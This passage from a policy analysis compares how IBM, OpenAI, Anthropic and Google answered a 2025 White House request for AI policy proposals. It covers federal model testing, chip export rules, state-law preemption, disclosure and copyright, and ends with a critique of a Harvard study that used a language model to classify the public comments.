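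IBM then supported giving the institute a basis in law and having it test models before release. On 21 October 2024, four months before its submission, IBM signed a letter to congressional leaders organized by the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ITI and ARI (2024) asked Congress to authorize and fund an institute focused on research and on "pre-deployment testing and evaluation" of AI systems. More than 60 organizations signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several safety groups, so we can't tell from the letter how much IBM cared about the matter.

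The signatories pointed to two bills, including the Future of AI Innovation Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill* describes an institute that would develop evaluations and voluntary standards with industry. Such a bill is compatible with IBM's 2025 requests, because a company can support voluntary government tests and still oppose a legal duty to hire an outside auditor. Congress did not pass it that year.

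The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The new name reflected the administration's move away from safety and towards rapid growth, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), but the center remained industry's main contact for testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. IBM was not included, but this means little because its Granite models are not among the most powerful. By the time of the agreements, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

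Senators reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026, with CAISI in place of the institute. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* quotes several supporters, but not IBM. Press releases seldom include every supporter, so IBM's absence isn't evidence that it had changed its mind. One supporter quoted, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, said that Britain's equivalent of CAISI has ten times the staff and funding.

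On 2 June 2026, IBM praised a new executive order on AI and cybersecurity. In *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, Krishna (2026) focused on securing AI and the open-source software that society depends on, and promised to support the federal effort to protect the country's digital infrastructure. He did not mention CAISI or model testing. His praise is good evidence that IBM supports work on cybersecurity, which it also sells, but it doesn't show what IBM thinks of federal model testing.

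That testing has since become less open. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) also found that many details of the new federal process were confidential.

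By October 2026 the testing center had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried a November investigation by the Associated Press, which found that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The same investigation, in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), raised concerns about the center's independence because its staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

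Whatever IBM thinks of the center, this secrecy makes IBM's request on standards harder to fulfill, because companies can't easily agree on how to test a model if the government doesn't share its methods and results.

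## How did IBM's requests differ from those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google?

Three leading AI developers answered the White House within two weeks of IBM's letter. Anthropic (2025) wrote on 6 March, and Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote on 13 March. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is also dated 13 March. Like IBM, all three wanted the government to use more AI and to help American companies stay ahead of China. They differed from IBM most over whether the government should test powerful models. IBM proposed nothing on this subject.

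| Issue | IBM | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing of models | No proposal | Voluntary, with legal protection for participants | Keep the AI Safety Institute and build national security tests | Voluntary, with other countries accepting the results |
| Chip exports | Control hardware, but let distributors make small sales | Keep three tiers of countries, with more in the top one | Tighten controls | Ease the burden on cloud providers |
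| Exports of model weights | No controls | Balanced controls, "if any" | Control some weights | No position |
| State AI laws | Override them | Override frontier security laws for participants | No position | Override laws on frontier models |
| Disclosure | Training data | No general proposal | A common standard on development, testing and security | Model cards, no broad mandates |
| Fair use for training | Defend it | Defend it | No position | Defend it |
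| Energy | No position | Faster permits, new transmission lines | 50 gigawatts more by 2027 | Permit and grid reform |

### Government testing

In October 2024, all four companies signed a letter asking Congress to authorize the AI Safety Institute. Less than five months later, only Anthropic asked the White House to preserve it. Anthropic wanted the institute to build on its agreements with developers, and NIST to design national security tests with the military and the intelligence agencies, which the government would need classified computers to run. Anthropic wrote that developers "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them, but that the government first had to be able to gather that evidence. This sequence partly addresses IBM's worry about "untested solutions", because officials would try out the tests before developers had to run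 them.

OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the institute as a single "front door" through which companies could deal with the whole federal government. Companies that volunteered would keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities. In return, they would get classified threat intelligence, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from liability, including exemption from state laws on the security of frontier models. OpenAI did not say that a model would have to pass any test, so a company could apparently earn the exemption by taking part, whatever the government found.

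Google wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary evaluations for major risks, though it did not name the institute. It thought the government's ability to evaluate models was especially valuable where officials have unique expertise, such as chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Google also proposed that a developer go through a narrow set of tests with its home government, and that other countries then admit the model without testing it again. This approach, which Google called "test once, run everywhere", would spare global companies from repeating tests, but foreign governments would have to trust tests they had not run.

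IBM mentioned testing mainly as something companies would do to their own systems. Google held much the same principle as IBM, that regulation should apply to uses of AI. It wanted rules for particular applications, pointing out that autocorrect is less risky than AI in an emergency room, and it opposed "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of models. But Google also wanted officials to be able to check the most capable models for dangerous abilities, so the principle doesn't explain why IBM left the government out of testing.

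### Chips and model weights

The companies were responding to the Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had issued in January 2025. The rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), divided the world into three groups. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies could get advanced chips fairly freely. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused. Every other country had a quota equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 2025 to 2027, though approved data center operators could get more.

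Lehane wanted to keep the three tiers but open the top one to countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and were unlikely to let chips leak. The middle tier would shrink to countries with a history of letting chips reach China or its allies.

Google objected that the rule placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. The rule's limits would worry a company with data centers in many countries. To get a single approval for its data centers around the world, an American company had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group.

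Anthropic wanted tighter export controls. It asked the administration to spend more on enforcement and to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia sold to China that existing controls did not cover. It also proposed requiring countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. Anthropic wanted export limits on "certain model weights" too, but did not specify which. IBM did not address theft, whereas Anthropic argued that a thief who stole one frontier model would get the product of all the computing power that Washington had tried to deny its rivals.

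### The Low Processing Performance exception

IBM wanted to loosen License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP), a small part of the Diffusion Rule, while Anthropic wanted to tighten the exception.

The exception let a buyer outside the embargoed countries receive a limited number of advanced chips each calendar year without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit in units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Each buyer could receive 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Anthropic used that chip count and put the price of such an order at roughly $40 million. The seller needed a written statement from the buyer that the buyer was within the limit, and had to send the bureau a copy within 30 days of shipping. The seller also had to notify the bureau before any shipment of 3.2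 million units, or about 200 H100s.

Anthropic wanted a lower limit because these orders went ahead without review and did not count against a country's quota. Its concern has some basis, since thirty buyers in one country, each using a full year's allowance, could import more than that country's entire three-year quota. The bureau counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, but that helps only if officials can find out which buyers have the same parent.

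IBM asked the bureau to "amend and clarify" the exception so that sellers could use distributors and other intermediaries, and so that chips could change hands within a country, provided the exporter knew who the final owner was. It did not ask for a change to the limit. The request was mostly for a change rather than a clarification, because the bureau's explanation of the rule expressly excludes sales through distributors, and the binding text doesn't authorize transfers within a country. *New BIS License Type C75* (2025), a notice to exporters, lists both exclusions. But IBM had some reason to ask for clarity about distributors, since the binding text doesn't mention them and refers to shipments that pass through "more than one intermediate consignee".

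The bureau could have granted both requests, since it could lower the limit and still allow more sales channels. However, each extra intermediary is another point where chips can disappear. IBM's condition would help with the original sale, but probably less with later transfers, when the exporter may have lost track of the chips.

Neither company got the amendment it wanted, because the administration abandoned the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were to take effect, officials announced that they would rescind and replace it and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the rule was still formally in place because the bureau had not published a formal notice.

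The replacement came in stages. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to review exports of some advanced chips to China case by case, the opposite of what Anthropic had wanted. In November it issued a rule on Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centers (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026), which took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the rule restores older license requirements and adds new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared that chips would be diverted. Buyers headquartered in the United States are largely exempt in those five countries.

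Gayed (2026), an investment newsletter, reported in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that the bureau had also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. The return of the older requirements is consistent with that report. If Gayed is right, the LPP exception and the controls on closed model weights are presumably gone too. Export controls on AI would then focus on hardware and access to it, which is close to what IBM asked for. Anthropic got some of the action it wanted on smuggling through third countries, and the exemption for American companies addresses part of Google's complaint. The government did not adopt OpenAI's revised tiers.

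### State laws, disclosure and copyright

IBM asked for the broadest federal override of state laws. Google concentrated on laws affecting frontier models, though it also wanted a single national approach to privacy. OpenAI's Chris Lehane complained about 781 AI bills in the states, but the exemption he described covered laws on frontier model security. His example was California's SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models that the governor had vetoed in 2024. The requests probably differed because state laws on hiring or lending tools would burden IBM's customers, whereas a law like SB 1047 would mainly burden the companies that train the largest models. Anthropic trains such models too, but it did not mention overriding state laws.

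IBM was more willing than Google to support disclosure about training data. It argued that knowing where a model's data came from builds more trust than restricting access to its weights. Google preferred model cards, short documents in which developers describe a model, and opposed any mandate that would expose trade secrets, help competitors copy a product, or show attackers how to get around safeguards. Its objection is strongest for details of safeguards and weaker for a general description of training data, which would be of little use to an attacker. Anthropic wanted companies to agree on a common standard for disclosing how they develop, test and secure their models. The government would learn more about dangerous abilities from this than from a list of datasets.

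Disclosing datasets also affects copyright, because it can help authors find out whether a developer used their work. IBM still wanted the government to defend fair use, as Google and OpenAI did. OpenAI's Lehane went furthest, warning that if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". His argument is about what the law should achieve, and doesn't settle whether training on a particular book is fair use or whether developers could pay for a license instead. Anthropic did not mention copyright.

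### Forecasts and business interests

IBM was the only one of the four that did not mention energy. Anthropic projected that by 2027 the computers training a single frontier model would draw about five gigawatts, and it wanted the country to build 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for AI by then. Google called a possible shortage of new energy the main near-term constraint on AI infrastructure. OpenAI proposed a transmission program on the scale of the interstate highways. IBM's Granite models are far from the frontier, so the company has less need for power on that scale.

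The companies also expected different things from AI. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work alone for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that the industry was approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), without giving a date. He noted that computers had once taken 20 years to beat humans on a new benchmark and now took one or two. Google cited "progress toward" AGI as a reason for new federal work on security. IBM offered no forecast and treated new models as upgrades to the platforms agencies already had, much like ordinary business software. That view gives little reason to build a federal testing program.

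Anthropic reported that its own tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, showed "concerning improvements" in the model's ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. Voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes supported the finding. Anthropic also tested DeepSeek R1 and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious.

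Anthropic's submission gives no scores for either model, and Anthropic had a stake in the policies it was recommending. The DeepSeek result measures whether R1 answered, not how useful its answers were, and Anthropic acknowledged that R1 did not have dangerous capabilities. Still, this evidence was much more recent than IBM's. Anthropic dates its full report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 24 February, four days before IBM's letter, while IBM relied on a RAND study of models from the summer of 2023.

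OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about chips and testing, seemingly because they worried about different things. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote mostly about losing to China and about regulation that would slow American companies down. Anthropic was also concerned about China, but it gave more attention to what the models could help people do. Forecasts and business don't fully explain the disagreement, since both companies expected very capable AI soon and sell similar products.

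The companies' business interests are easier to see in their requests about government purchasing. Each described an efficient government that would buy more of its products. IBM's preference for shared platforms would favor established contractors. OpenAI's Lehane wanted agencies to buy from frontier labs, "not just their legacy IT providers". He proposed faster security approval for AI tools and suggested that one criterion could be whether a company's own model ranked in the top 20 on a recognized test. Google warned against relying on "insecure legacy vendors" and wanted agencies to be able to move their data between competing clouds.

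### The Harvard analysis

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, compared these submissions with thousands of others. Paulo Carvão is a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and a former IBM executive. The other two were Harvard undergraduates. They read 45 submissions closely, including all four discussed here, and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, to sort all 10,068 comments by type of author and by worldview. Each comment could get two of six labels: accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI, and national security hawk.

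Before the full run, the researchers compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed about 99% of the time on the type of author and about 85% of the time on worldview, though this is a limited check because both can make the same mistake. The researchers used Gemini because it was much cheaper, and corrected a few mistakes by hand afterwards. They discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Only 16 of the remaining 9,583 came from large technology companies.

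Carvão and colleagues found that the industry broadly agreed on American leadership and light regulation, but that companies' positions otherwise differed. They described OpenAI as accelerationist and Anthropic as both a rare safety advocate and a national security hawk. Google shared some positions with both the accelerationists and the responsible AI advocates. IBM was a responsible AI advocate, along with Microsoft and Intel, and an open AI innovator, along with Meta. Civil society groups cared more about fairness, accountability and legal remedies, which companies seldom discussed.

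The broad division is believable, but some details need checking. The paper quotes Anthropic as warning that the theft of one model could "collapse the export control regime", but Anthropic wrote that it could "significantly harm" the regime.

IBM's first label is also debatable. Gemini was instructed to classify comments about American leadership in a global race as national security hawks, and not as responsible AI unless they focused clearly on fairness or ethics. IBM wrote at length about a "global race for technological supremacy" and said much less about fairness. Carvão and colleagues based the label on IBM's support for documentation, clear roles and voluntary assessments. By that standard, a company can count as a responsible AI advocate even if it opposes mandatory audits and leaves out government testing.
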